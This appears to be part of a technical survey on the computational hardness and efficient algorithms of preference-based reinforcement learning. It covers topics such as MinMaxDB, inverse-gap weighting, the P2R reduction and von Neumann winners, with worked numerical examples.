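*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under a complexity assumption, some learning problems have no fast algorithm, even one that avoids the search that defeats OLIVE. In these problems, the optimal value of every state, and of every action in it, is linear in d known features. Transitions are deterministic, there are only two actions, and the learner may query any state instead of having to reach it. Earlier work had shown that a number of samples polynomial in d is enough to learn a good policy, but the paper proves that no randomized algorithm can do so in time polynomial in d unless NP = RP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

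The proof turns a logic puzzle into an environment. The puzzle is a formula made of clauses with three variables each, and at most one assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses. Each state of the environment represents an assignment. The agent sees a clause that the current assignment violates and flips one of its three variables. At least one of the three flips brings the assignment closer to the solution. (A small change reduces the three actions to two.) The agent earns a large reward for reaching the solution. If it runs out of steps, it earns a reward so rarely that a polynomial-time learner will almost certainly see only zeros, but this rare reward makes the value functions linear. Any algorithm that learned a good policy quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly.

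Regression with neural networks is hard in the worst case but often works in practice, so Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, ask whether exploration is hard even for a learner that can already do regression. They study block MDPs, environments with a small number of hidden states in which a decoding function recovers the hidden state from each observation. The learner knows only a class that contains this function. Regression here means predicting a label whose average depends on the hidden state.

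They prove two results, both about all algorithms and both under cryptographic assumptions:

- For some families of block MDPs, finding policies that reach every hidden state takes more time than regression, by a factor larger than any fixed polynomial in the size of the problem that one chooses in advance.
- For some families, any algorithm that learns a good policy with the help of a regression oracle needs either exponential time or an exponentially accurate oracle.

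The difficulty comes from a lack of labels. Regression needs examples labeled with some information about the hidden state, but an exploring learner never observes that state and has to compare observations with each other. Golowich and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which each observation contains a very noisy equation about a secret key. Suppose each equation is correct 51% of the time. A learner whose labels are right 75% of the time can combine a label and an observation into an equation that is correct 50.5% of the time, while a learner without labels has to combine two observations, and the resulting equation is correct only 50.02% of the time. The cryptographic assumption is that such equations become disproportionately harder to solve as the noise approaches 50%. The full proof needs longer episodes than the toy problem because random actions already explore well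 in short ones.

Golowich and colleagues also list cases in which exploration does reduce to regression: problems with a single step, problems with deterministic transitions, and problems where the learner already has a dataset that covers everything. Kane and colleagues' environment is deterministic and still hard, but it has a separate state for every assignment of the variables, whereas a block MDP has few hidden states.

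Language models fall partly under these exceptions, since a response can be treated as either a single action or a sequence of deterministic steps, but the exceptions are of limited help. The single-step reduction explores by choosing actions at random, which is hopeless with 10^470 possible responses. The deterministic reduction requires all possible texts to correspond to a small number of hidden states. A later section covers a running-time lower bound specific to language models.

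### From rewards to preferences

All these theorems concern numerical rewards or no rewards at all. A hardness result for rewards carries over to preferences if a learner who sees rewards can simulate the judge. When rewards are deterministic, the learner can do this by running two policies, adding up the rewards along each trajectory and drawing the winner with the Bradley–Terry probability. It can then run any preference-based algorithm on these simulated comparisons. A fast algorithm for preferences would therefore give a fast algorithm for rewards, so learning from preferences is at least as hard as learning from rewards.

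Kane and colleagues' rewards are partly random, but the argument still works. Until the learner finds the solution to the puzzle, all trajectories have almost exactly the same expected reward, so a fair coin can simulate each comparison, and no polynomial number of comparisons would reveal the difference. However, this argument extends only the computational half of their result to preferences. The claim that a polynomial amount of data suffices would need a separate proof.

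Golowich and colleagues' first result involves no rewards, so it applies to exploration regardless of the feedback that follows. Their second result depends on the oracle, and a preference-based learner would probably use one that fits functions of two inputs. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) shows that having two inputs can make a difference. It defines two-context regression, which predicts a label from a pair of observations when the label's average depends only on the two hidden states behind them. Under a mild condition, this oracle is necessary and sufficient for exploring block MDPs. The theorem does not directly cover an oracle for fitting preference functions, because these must satisfy P(a, b) + P(b, a) = 1 and usually compare whole trajectories.

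Dann and colleagues' theorem does not apply to preference-based algorithms, because it is about the particular optimization that OLIVE performs. The maximum-cut example shows that the optimistic step is hard to compute for these algorithms too.

### Open questions and recent answers

Rohatgi and Foster's theorem identifies the weakest oracle that suffices for block MDPs, which Golowich and colleagues had left as an open question. Rohatgi and Foster also show that ordinary regression on single observations is enough if the learner can reset to any observation it has already seen. A language model can do this easily by resuming from any earlier point in a text. They give cryptographic evidence that the corresponding oracle is not enough for low-rank MDPs, a broader family than block MDPs, even with resets.

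Under a stronger assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles, Kane and colleagues proved that the running time grows faster than any polynomial, and they asked whether this lower bound could be made exponential. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) proves an exponential bound for the version with three actions. Karimi (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, shows that the problem remains hard even if the values of every policy in a set are linear, not just those of the optimal policy. The problem is NP-hard if the set consists of greedy policies. Under a similar assumption about logic puzzles, it takes exponential time if the set contains softmax policies, which choose actions that look better with higher probability.

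The efficient algorithms published in 2026 mostly rely on deterministic transitions. Mhammedi and colleagues study linear Bellman completeness, the assumption that a Bellman update of a linear value function is again linear. Earlier methods needed only polynomially many samples, but they relied on global optimism, which is intractable even in this linear case. The new algorithm runs in polynomial time when transitions are deterministic, even if rewards and starting states are random. For large action sets, it needs only an oracle that finds the best action for a given linear function. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for deterministic transitions under the assumption that every policy's values are linear. Under that assumption, no known algorithm is efficient in both data and computation when transitions are random and the learner has to explore without a simulator.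 The case of random transitions and many actions also remains open under linear Bellman completeness.

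## Replacing the confidence set with an online regression oracle

In the contextual problem, a learner can predict how the available actions would fare against each other and then choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the predictions. This requires no confidence set, so the learner avoids the optimistic search.

This approach answers a question left open by the paper that introduced the problem. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann et al., 2015) proposed the von Neumann winner as the learner's goal and gave three algorithms for it. One of them, SparringEXP4.P, runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks one of the two actions, and the outcome counts as a gain for one copy and an equal loss for the other. With K actions, N policies and T rounds, the regret is of order √(KT log N), which is the best possible rate. But each copy keeps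 a weight for every policy, which is impractical for large classes. For example, a class whose policies take 100 bits to describe has about 10^30 members, and each copy would have to store that many weights.

The other two algorithms never list the policies. They assume a classification oracle, which takes a list of contexts with a loss for each action and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. The learner compares random pairs for m rounds, uses the oracle to compute an approximate von Neumann winner from the results, and plays it afterwards. The random rounds add regret of order m. The estimates are off by about K√(log N/m), and this error adds to the regret in every later round. The two sources of regret balance when m is about (KT)^(2/3)(log N)^(1/3), so the regret grows as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000. These algorithms are also efficient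 only in theory. With ten actions, a million policies and a million rounds, the better of the two bounds on the number of oracle calls is about 10^11, ignoring constants.

### Inverse-gap weighting in ordinary bandits

The method for closing this gap came from ordinary contextual bandits, where the learner sees the numerical loss of the action it took. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, give an algorithm called SquareCB that needs only an online regression oracle. The oracle's predictions ŷ of the actual losses y must satisfy

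Σ (ŷ − y)² − min over f of Σ (f(z) − y)² ≤ Reg(T)

on any sequence of T inputs z (here a context and an action), where f ranges over the function class. If the true function is in the class, Reg(T) also bounds the total squared distance between the predictions and the true average losses, up to random fluctuations. A later section asks whether a neural network trained by gradient descent can meet this condition.

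SquareCB finds the action with the lowest predicted loss and gives every other action a probability of

1/(K + γ × gap),

where the gap is how much higher that action's predicted loss is. The remaining probability goes to the apparent best action. Abe and Long proposed this rule, inverse-gap weighting, for linear problems in 1999. With ten actions and γ = 100, an action tied with the apparent best gets a probability of 10%, and an action that looks worse by 0.4 gets 2%.

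The rule works because a mistake that causes high regret also produces a large prediction error. Suppose the action that looks worse by 0.4 is actually better by 0.2. The learner loses about 0.2 per round by neglecting it, but still tries it in 2% of rounds. Each trial adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the total squared error, or 0.0072 per round on average. For a class of a million functions, an oracle can keep Reg(T) below 28, so the mistake can last about 3,800 rounds. With a larger γ, the learner spends fewer rounds on bad actions but takes longer to correct such mistakes.

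The expected regret of a round is at most γ times the expected squared error plus K/γ, up to constants. Summing over all rounds and choosing γ well gives regret of order √(KT · Reg(T)). This bound depends on the number of actions K instead of the eluder dimension, which can be a large improvement for complicated classes. Foster and Rakhlin note that optimistic algorithms can have regret proportional to the number of functions in the class when the class lacks special structure. SquareCB also runs quickly, since each round takes about K times as long as one prediction.

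### MinMaxDB

The algorithm of Saha and Krishnamurthy, MinMaxDB, extends this idea to comparisons. It represents preferences on a scale from −1 to 1. Let f⋆(x)[a, b] be twice the probability that a beats b in context x, minus one, so that an even match has value 0 and a certain win has value 1. For each context these values form a K × K matrix in which f⋆[a, b] = −f⋆[b, a]. MinMaxDB assumes realizability and an online regression oracle for these matrices. Each round has three steps:

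1. Predict the outcome of every pair of actions in the current context, and collect the predictions in a matrix Ŷ.
2. Find a probability distribution p over the actions that satisfies, for every action i, Σ_b Ŷ[i, b] p[b] + 2/(γ p[i]) ≤ 5K/γ.
3. Draw both actions independently from p, observe which one wins, and update the oracle with the result.

The sum in step 2 is the predicted advantage of action i over an action drawn from p. The condition keeps this advantage small, so no action looks much better than the learner's own random choice. It also forces the learner to try everything. If s is the predicted disadvantage of action i against p, the condition rearranges to

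p[i] ≥ 2/(5K + γs),

which is inverse-gap weighting as a lower limit.

With two actions, the condition can easily be solved by hand. Suppose the oracle predicts an advantage of 0.4 for the stronger action, which means a 70% chance of winning. At γ = 100, the learner may play the weaker action with any probability between about 0.04 and 0.19. The lower limit keeps the learner checking the prediction, and the upper limit keeps it from playing an apparently worse action too often. At γ = 1000, the range is about 0.005 to 0.02. For a class of a million functions, the theorem sets γ to 100 for about 7,000 rounds and to 1000 for about 700,000.

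Since both actions come from the same distribution, the learner often compares an action with itself. If the weaker action has a probability of 2%, this happens in 96% of rounds. The outcome is then a coin flip that carries no information, so no one needs to judge those rounds.

Step 2 becomes simpler when the preferences come from a reward function. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) shows that inverse-gap weighting on the predicted rewards then gives the same guarantee up to constants. The learner needs K predictions per round instead of one for each pair, and it no longer has to solve a condition.

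### Best-response regret

MinMaxDB's guarantee concerns a measure that Saha and Krishnamurthy call best-response regret. In each round, a rival who knows the true preferences and the learner's distribution p picks the action that does best against p. The regret of the round is that action's advantage,

max over i of Σ_b f⋆(x)[i, b] p[b].

Dudík and colleagues instead measure regret against a single policy, fixed for all rounds. Best-response regret is stricter. For a finite set of N policies, the fixed-policy regret exceeds best-response regret by at most √(T log(N/δ)), with probability at least 1 − δ.

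The measure suits the general preference model because it does not require a best action to exist. It also accounts for the learner's randomization, which is essential in a cycle. In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, if the learner chooses A and B, the rival replies with A, which ties with A and usually beats B. Every fixed pair has such a winning reply, so regret measured on the actual choices would grow in proportion to T. A learner that plays the von Neumann winner has no best-response regret.

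### The proof

Fix a round and a rival action i. The rival's true advantage over p is its predicted advantage plus the average prediction error

e = Σ_b (f⋆[i, b] − Ŷ[i, b]) p[b].

By the condition in step 2, the predicted advantage is at most 5K/γ − 2/(γp[i]). For the error, the inequality

e ≤ (γ/4) p[i] e² + 1/(γp[i])

holds for any number e, because the right side minus the left is a perfect square. Adding the two bounds more than cancels the terms with p[i] in the denominator. What remains of the error term, p[i]e², is at most the expected squared error on the pair that the learner draws, since the first action drawn is i with probability p[i]. Therefore

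regret of the round ≤ 5K/γ + (γ/4) × expected squared error.

This per-round inequality holds whatever the true preferences are and however bad the predictions are. It requires a suitable p, and Saha and Krishnamurthy use a minimax argument to prove that one exists whenever γ ≥ 2K.

Consider a game in which the learner picks p and an opponent then picks a distribution q over the K conditions to maximize the weighted average of their left sides. This average is linear in q and convex in p, so by the minimax theorem the value of the game does not change if the opponent moves first. The learner can then copy q, mixing in a share K/γ of the uniform distribution so that no probability is zero. Since Ŷ[a, b] = −Ŷ[b, a], the predicted advantage of q over itself is zero. The uniform share adds at most K/γ. The terms 2/(γp[i]) add at most 4K/γ on average, because each p[i] is at least half of q[i].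 The total is at most 5K/γ, as required.

The argument shows that p exists but does not construct it. To compute p, the learner solves a convex problem with K variables and K constraints, which takes time polynomial in K. The optimistic step of the previous section was hard because it maximized a convex function. Here the learner only needs to find a point that satisfies convex constraints. A numerical error of order K/γ changes the regret bound by only a constant factor.

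Summing the per-round inequality over T rounds gives (γ/4) Reg(T) + 5KT/γ. With γ = √(20KT/Reg(T)), the bound is

best-response regret ≤ √(5 · K · T · Reg(T)),

provided that T is at least 4K · Reg(T). This is the √T rate that Dudík and colleagues had achieved only with an algorithm that lists every policy. The two papers make different assumptions, however. MinMaxDB needs realizability and an online oracle for regression, while Dudík and colleagues need no realizability and use an offline oracle for classification. A later section covers the obstacles to removing realizability.

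### Rates for particular classes

The regret depends on how well a regression method can do on the class in question. Saha and Krishnamurthy list several cases, three of which appear below without constants:

| Function class | Regression method | Reg(T) | Best-response regret | Time per regression update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N functions | Exponential weights | log N | √(KT log N) | Proportional to N |
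| Linear in d features | Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster | d log(T/d) | √(dKT log(T/d)) | About d² |
| Linear, any number of features | Online gradient descent | √T | √K · T^(3/4) | About d |

MinMaxDB is efficient relative to its oracle, but whether the oracle is efficient depends on the class. For an arbitrary finite class, the regression method with the best guarantee keeps a weight for every function, just as SparringEXP4.P keeps one for every policy. The linear methods in the table run quickly. Gradient descent's bound has the worse rate in T but does not grow with the number of features. Ignoring constants, gradient descent has the better guarantee over a million rounds once there are more than about 110 features.

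For linear classes, optimism is also feasible when the number of actions is small. Saha and Krishnamurthy describe a method that computes a confidence interval for each pair of actions, then solves a linear program to choose the learner's distribution over pairs. Its regret is of order d log(KT)√T, which is lower than MinMaxDB's when there are many more actions than features. Such confidence intervals are not usually available for general function classes.

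The bound for finite classes does not include κ, the factor that measures how flat the logistic function becomes, because MinMaxDB predicts win probabilities and never has to convert them to rewards. Its best-response regret still limits the loss in reward under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose rewards differ by at most 10. Because the logistic function is concave for positive gaps, an action whose reward is z below the best loses to the best action by an advantage of at least about z/10. The regret in reward is therefore at most about ten times the best-response regret, whereas κ would be about 22,000.

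Fast regression methods can reintroduce κ into the regret. For win probabilities that are a logistic function of d features, Saha and Krishnamurthy list a method with Reg(T) of order κ²d log T, which makes the regret proportional to κ. They also list a simpler method with Reg(T) of order √T, which avoids κ, but the regret then grows as T^(3/4).

### Deciding when to ask for a comparison

MinMaxDB observes a comparison in every round, whereas AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, requests one only when the best action is uncertain. AURORA assumes that preferences contain no cycles, so each candidate function has a best action in every context. It keeps all the functions that are close to the oracle's past predictions on the pairs queried so far, and lists the best action under each. If the list contains only one action, the learner plays it twice and requests no comparison. Otherwise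 it draws a pair from the list and requests a comparison. It draws uniformly at first, then switches to MinMaxDB's rule once the accumulated uncertainty reaches the order of √T.

Deciding whether to query therefore requires a version space again. The search is easier than the one in PbOP because it is over functions in a single context rather than policies over whole trajectories. But in every round, AURORA still has to determine for each of K actions whether some function in the set makes that action the best. Until it switches rules, it also has to find the largest disagreement about any pair of listed actions each time it queries. Sekhari and colleagues leave practical implementations to future work. One possible route is an earlier optimistic algorithm for ordinary bandits, which Foster and Rakhlin describe as efficient in its number of calls to a regression oracle.

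In return, AURORA can make far fewer queries on easy problems. Let the gap Δ be the smallest advantage of the best action over any other, across all contexts, and let d be the eluder dimension. Ignoring logarithms and the number of actions, the regret is at most the smaller of √T and d/Δ, and the number of queries is at most the smaller of T and d²/Δ². With d = 10 and Δ = 0.2, d²/Δ² is 2,500. But the full bound also includes a factor of the number of actions cubed, which raises this figure to 2.5 million for ten actions. A clear gap in every context is also unrealistic, since two answers to a prompt are often about equally good. A more general version of the theorem adds a term for the rounds in which the gap is small.

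On hard problems, an algorithm can't make far fewer queries without incurring more regret. Sekhari and colleagues prove that an algorithm whose regret is always at most order T^(1−β) must make at least order T^(2β) queries on some problem. At β = 1/2, an algorithm with √T regret must query in a constant fraction of rounds on some problem. At β = 1/4, regret may grow as T^(3/4), and the lower bound falls to order √T queries. Over a million rounds, that is regret on the order of 31,600 and queries on the order of 1,000.

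The algorithms of Dudík and colleagues with T^(2/3) regret look better by this standard. They use comparisons only in their random phase, about T^(2/3) in total. The lower bound at β = 1/3 is also T^(2/3), so no algorithm with the same regret guarantee can improve on this dependence on T.

Sekhari and colleagues also apply AURORA to multi-step problems by running a separate copy for each step. This works because they assume a more informative judge, an expert who compares two individual actions by how well things would go if the expert took over afterwards. For H steps, the regret bound is H times the single-step bound, minus a term for how much the expert's own choices can be improved, so the learner can outperform the expert.

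### Offline oracles

An online oracle has to predict well on any sequence of inputs, including one an adversary chooses. Developers more often train a model on a fixed dataset, which corresponds to an offline oracle. Most results for offline oracles concern ordinary rewards. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) proposes a unified framework for algorithms that use these oracles and notes that earlier guarantees required contexts drawn independently from one distribution. Sekhari and colleagues expect that their preference algorithm could use an offline regression oracle under a similar condition, but do not prove it.

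*Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, November 2026) comes closer to the original question of Dudík and colleagues because it does not assume realizability. It gives an algorithm with regret of order √(KT log N), up to logarithmic factors, that uses only an offline optimization oracle, which takes a list of contexts and costs and returns the lowest total cost that any policy can achieve. The algorithm adds random noise to the policies' past scores at sampled contexts and favours actions chosen by the policy with the best noisy score. Earlier algorithms of this kind had regret of order T^(2/3) or worse when the losses could change arbitrarily from round to round.

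The theorem does not cover a natural use of this algorithm, which is to run two copies against each other, as SparringEXP4.P does with an older algorithm. It requires the losses to be fixed before play begins, but when two copies compete, each copy's losses depend on what the other has learned from earlier rounds. The theorem also requires that the learner can sample contexts freely, which is realistic for a company with a large collection of prompts.

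### Too many actions

The most serious limitation of the regression approach is that it scales poorly with the number of actions. With 1,000 actions, MinMaxDB needs predictions for 499,500 pairs in every round, and for a class of a million functions its regret bound is uninformative for about the first 140,000 rounds. With the 10^470 possible responses of a language model, the learner cannot write down the distribution p.

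A better analysis would not remove this dependence on K in general. Sekhari and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) on some problem, because unrelated actions must be tried separately. Even when the function class connects the actions, Foster and Rakhlin cite an earlier computational lower bound suggesting that no efficient reduction of this type can depend only logarithmically on K.

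Guarantees for large action sets therefore rely on additional structure. If the actions are the points of a d-dimensional ball, a variant of SquareCB has regret of order √(dT · Reg(T)), where d replaces the number of actions. *Interactive Machine Learning* handles large and continuous action sets by adding a sampling oracle, which draws actions from a base distribution.

A language model can serve as a sampling oracle, since it draws responses from its own distribution. The learner could sample a modest number of responses to each prompt and apply inverse-gap weighting to those alone. It would then compete only with the best response in the sample. If one response in 1,000 is good, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing a good one. Evaluating that sample takes 1,000 predictions per prompt with a reward model and about half a million with a general preference model. The approach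 is practical when the starting model produces good responses fairly often, but it does little to find responses that the model almost never produces.

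## Reducing multi-step preference learning to ordinary reinforcement learning

The regression approach assigns a probability to every available action, which is impractical in a multi-step problem because the learner chooses between whole policies. Wang and colleagues instead use an existing reinforcement learning algorithm to explore. This algorithm requires a numerical reward for what it has just done, so they infer one from comparisons. If the inferred rewards are accurate enough, preference learning needs no exploration methods of its own.

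### The preference-to-reward interface

A component called the Preference-to-Reward Interface (P2R) supplies the rewards. It first runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a permanent point of comparison. Comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, so P2R estimates how much better each trajectory is than τ₀. It also maintains a confidence set, which at the start contains every reward function in the class. Whenever the base algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory τ, P2R goes through these steps:

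1. If τ already has a label, return it.
2. Find the largest disagreement between any two functions in the confidence set about the gap r(τ) − r(τ₀). If it is below 2ε₀, where ε₀ is a tolerance, return the gap according to any function in the set.
3. Otherwise, ask people to compare τ with τ₀ m times, and return the gap for which the Bradley–Terry model predicts the observed share of wins. If τ wins 88% of the time, its label is about 2.
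4. After asking, discard every function whose total squared error on the labels from step 3 exceeds ε₀²/4.

P2R needs each label from step 3 to be accurate by itself, because it does not fit a reward function by maximum likelihood. It therefore repeats each comparison m times, where m is of order dκ²/ε₀² and d is the eluder dimension of the reward class. With d = 10 and ε₀ = 0.1, that is about 26,000 comparisons of the same two trajectories at κ = 5, and 23 million at κ = 150, ignoring constants and logarithms. But at most d trajectories reach step 3, because a trajectory gets there only when the earlier labels don't predict its reward accurately, and the eluder dimension limits how often that can happen.

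The repeated judgments must also be independent. A person shown the same pair 26,000 times would presumably keep giving the same answer, so P2R would need many judges who share one reward function. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their extension to rankings, which assumes that an evaluator can independently rank many copies of the same two items.

### How reward errors affect the base algorithm

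With high probability, every label is within 2ε₀ of the true gap, so the base algorithm has to tolerate errors of this size. If it still finds a policy within ε of the best when every reward is off by up to g(ε), P2R can set ε₀ = g(ε)/2.

Tabular algorithms tolerate such errors. If the reward of each step is off by at most ε/(4H), no policy's value over H steps changes by more than ε/4. A policy within ε/2 of the best under the inaccurate rewards is therefore within ε of the best under the true rewards.

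Wang and colleagues also show how to make any other algorithm robust to small errors in the rewards. The learner replaces each reward r with either 2H or −2H, chosen at random so that the expected value is r. A small error in r then changes the probability of each choice only slightly. If the algorithm runs for C episodes and each reward is off by at most 1/C, the probability of any sequence of draws changes by at most a factor of e, so a failure probability of δ becomes at most 3δ.

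However, this conversion requires far more human feedback. The total number of comparisons is of order d²κ²/g(ε)², which becomes d²κ²C² when g(ε) is 1/C. The number of comparisons then grows with the square of the number of episodes. P2R otherwise keeps the two separate, which is one of its main attractions.

### The search that remains

Step 2 still searches a confidence set, but this search is much easier than the one in PbOP because it concerns one trajectory at a time and involves no policies. For linear rewards, which include tabular rewards as a special case, the set is an intersection of ellipsoids. P2R only has to maximize and minimize a linear function over this set, and both are convex problems. For a finite class, P2R can check every function, which takes time proportional to the size of the class.

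For a neural network, the search is a constrained, non-convex problem with no general guarantee. If the optimizer misses a function that disagrees, P2R returns a wrong label without asking anyone, and later steps may not reveal the mistake. Wu and Sun avoid this search by measuring the disagreement between randomly drawn reward functions. The next section covers their method with the other randomized algorithms.

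The base algorithm may itself require a harder search. For general function classes, Wang and colleagues use two optimistic algorithms: GOLF, which searches over value functions, and OMLE, which searches over models of the environment. The reduction must also perform these searches. Wang and colleagues state that the whole procedure is computationally efficient for tabular problems, where the base algorithm only adds bonuses to rewards and then plans by dynamic programming.

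They also give P-OMLE, a version of OMLE for preferences that does use a likelihood fit. Its bound on the number of comparisons grows linearly with the eluder dimension of the rewards, while the bound for P2R with OMLE grows cubically. But P-OMLE also needs an optimistic search over rewards and transition models together.

### What the guarantee covers

The learner finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − 2δ, in as many episodes as the base algorithm needs with true rewards. For a tabular problem with ten states, two actions and five steps, the bound for ε = 0.5 is about 10,000 episodes, but about a million comparisons even if κ is only 5. Nearly all of these comparisons repeat the same 20 or so questions. Human feedback could therefore be the main expense, although P2R queries only when it is uncertain.

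The theorem bounds the number of episodes needed to find a good final policy, not the regret accumulated during learning. If exploration takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes, a learner that explores first and then repeats the final policy has regret of order T^(2/3) over T episodes, the same rate as the explore-first algorithms of Dudík and colleagues.

The guarantee also assumes that the link function, which converts reward gaps into win probabilities, is known and has a slope of at least 1/κ everywhere between −H and H. The fixed trajectory τ₀ comes from a random policy, so good trajectories may beat it almost every time. The slope is small for such large gaps, and estimating them takes many more comparisons. Estimating a gap of 8 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 300,000 comparisons, while 400 are enough for a gap near zero. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of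 the slope could replace the worst-case one. Comparing each new policy with a recent one, as Wu and Sun do, keeps the gaps small once both policies are good.

Knowing the link function is essential. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 90.3% of the time. The logistic function fits these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link function made of straight lines fits them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now compare B for certain with a gamble that gives A 61% of the time and C 39% of the time. B is better under the logistic function, but the gamble is better under the other one, and no amount of comparison data can settle which is right. (The example comes from Wang and colleagues, who print the two percentages in reverse order, which would make B better in both cases.)

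### Rewards for steps and rewards for trajectories

Most reinforcement learning algorithms use a reward after every step. P2R can supply one only if people compare individual state-action pairs, and the tabular result assumes that they do. If people compare whole trajectories, the base algorithm must be able to learn from a single reward per trajectory.

Seeing only a trajectory's total reward can make the problem exponentially harder. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs two-step problems with known transitions and rewards that depend on d features. A learner needs on the order of d²/ε² episodes if it sees the reward of each step, but a number exponential in d if it sees only the total, because the total behaves like the output of a ReLU neuron, whose eluder dimension is exponentially large. A comparison of two trajectories is even weaker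 feedback. So preference learning may be no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning from trajectory totals, but it can be much harder than learning from a reward at each step.

Chen, Jia and colleagues also show that a learner can fail if it takes the obvious shortcut of fitting one reward function to its data and then exploring optimistically as if that function were correct. An error in the fit can keep the learner in a region where new trajectories never reveal the error, and in the worst case it never finds a good policy. P2R avoids this problem because it checks for disagreement on every trajectory that the base algorithm visits.

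Their own solution chooses the reward function and the value function jointly, by maximizing the predicted value minus the errors of both fits. For trajectory totals, it needs on the order of C·d·H³/ε² episodes, where d now measures the size of the function classes and C is the coverability, a measure of how well a single data distribution could cover every policy. The version for preferences has the same rate, apart from a constant that depends on how steeply win probabilities respond to rewards. In general, the joint choice is a max-min problem, and they acknowledge that solving it is computationally inefficient. With deterministic transitions and numerical totals, it becomes a single maximization over value functions, because differences between successive values can replace the rewards.

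### Exploring before asking anyone

P2R asks for comparisons while the base algorithm is running, so training may have to wait for people to answer. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two activities. Their algorithm, REGIME, is for rewards that are linear in d known features:

1. Explore the environment without any reward, and build a transition model that is accurate on average under every policy.
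2. Use the model to choose pairs of policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered.
3. Run all the pairs, and only then ask people to compare the resulting trajectories.
4. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood, and plan for it.

People can make all the comparisons in parallel, and the same trajectories can be used to learn several rewards. The number of comparisons is of order κ²d²/ε², which does not depend on the number of states or actions. With 1,000 states, ten actions, ten features, κ = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 260,000 comparisons, while exploration takes about 10 billion pairs of trajectories (ignoring constants, logarithms and the length of an episode). The earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues needs a comparison for every pair of trajectories.

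Exploring without a reward is hard because the learner cannot ignore parts of the environment that turn out to be worthless. Wang and colleagues argue that it is at least as hard as reinforcement learning, which is why P2R leaves exploration to the base algorithm. Step 2 of REGIME also poses a computational problem because it maximizes a norm over pairs of policies, as in the maximum-cut example.

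More informative comparisons reduce the dependence on κ. In another version of REGIME, people compare two actions in the same state by the total reward they would lead to if the best policy took over afterwards. If a single bad action never lowers the total reward by more than 1, κ is about 5. With comparisons of whole trajectories, whose rewards can differ by 10, κ would be about 22,000.

### Finding a von Neumann winner

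Under the general preference model, there may be no reward to infer. The goal is then to find a von Neumann winner, an equilibrium strategy of a game in which two players each choose a policy and each player's payoff is the probability of winning the comparison.

Finding the von Neumann winner can differ from maximizing expected reward, even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Suppose one policy always earns 0, and another earns 5 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. The second policy has an expected reward of −1, but it is the von Neumann winner because it wins about 60% of comparisons. Wang and colleagues note that the two goals coincide when transitions are deterministic, as they are for language models.

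To find a von Neumann winner, the reduction gives each player a separate copy of the environment. If the judge looks only at final states, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end, each player can run an algorithm for adversarial MDPs, in which the rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. As in SparringEXP4.P, one player's gain is the other's loss. When both players have low regret, neither could have done much better with any fixed policy against the other's average play. A random mixture of one player's policies is then an approximate von Neumann winner.

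An ordinary planning oracle is not enough, because the reward depends on an opponent that keeps changing. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The von Neumann winner plays A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. But a learner that always plans against its opponent's last choice cycles through the three options, playing each a third of the time.

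For tabular problems, the two-player method is efficient and needs on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes, each with one comparison. With ten states (S), two actions (A), five steps (H) and ε = 0.1, that is 2.5 million episodes. For linear MDPs, where transitions and rewards are linear in d known features, Wang and colleagues obtain a polynomial bound of order d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, which comes to 6 × 10^23 with ten features and the same H and ε. When the judge considers whole trajectories, they fall back on an optimistic search over all plausible models for the policy that does best against its worst opponent.

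Earlier work left open whether a single-player algorithm could find the winner. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gives a partial answer with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which rewards each trajectory by how often it beats others from the same policy. One player is enough because the game is symmetric, so two copies that start with the same policy face the same rewards and make the same updates.

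The rewards still change as the policy changes, so SPO needs an algorithm with low regret under changing rewards. Its multi-step guarantee assumes a separate update for every possible history. In the ten-state example, there are 168,000 histories with five steps and about 540 billion with ten. In practice, Swamy and colleagues use standard deep reinforcement learning and compare each new trajectory with a short queue of recent ones. On cyclic preferences over three options, SPO almost exactly matched the von Neumann winner, while training on a reward model typically led to a policy that always chose the same option. On simulated control tasks with a true reward, SPO did at least as well as training on a reward model. When they flipped some preferences at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because it has no model to average out the noise.

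### Four oracles compared

The algorithms in this area assume oracles of very different strength:

| Oracle | What it hides | Polynomial-time versions |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood fitting | Finding the best fit in the whole class, which gradient descent on a network may miss | Linear rewards under the Bradley–Terry model |
| Planning for one reward | Exploration, if the transitions are unknown | Tabular and linear MDPs |
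| Reward-free exploration | Reaching everything that any policy can reach, with no reward as a guide | Tabular and linear MDPs |
| Equilibrium solving | Learning while the opponent keeps changing the reward | Tabular and linear MDPs, if only final states matter |

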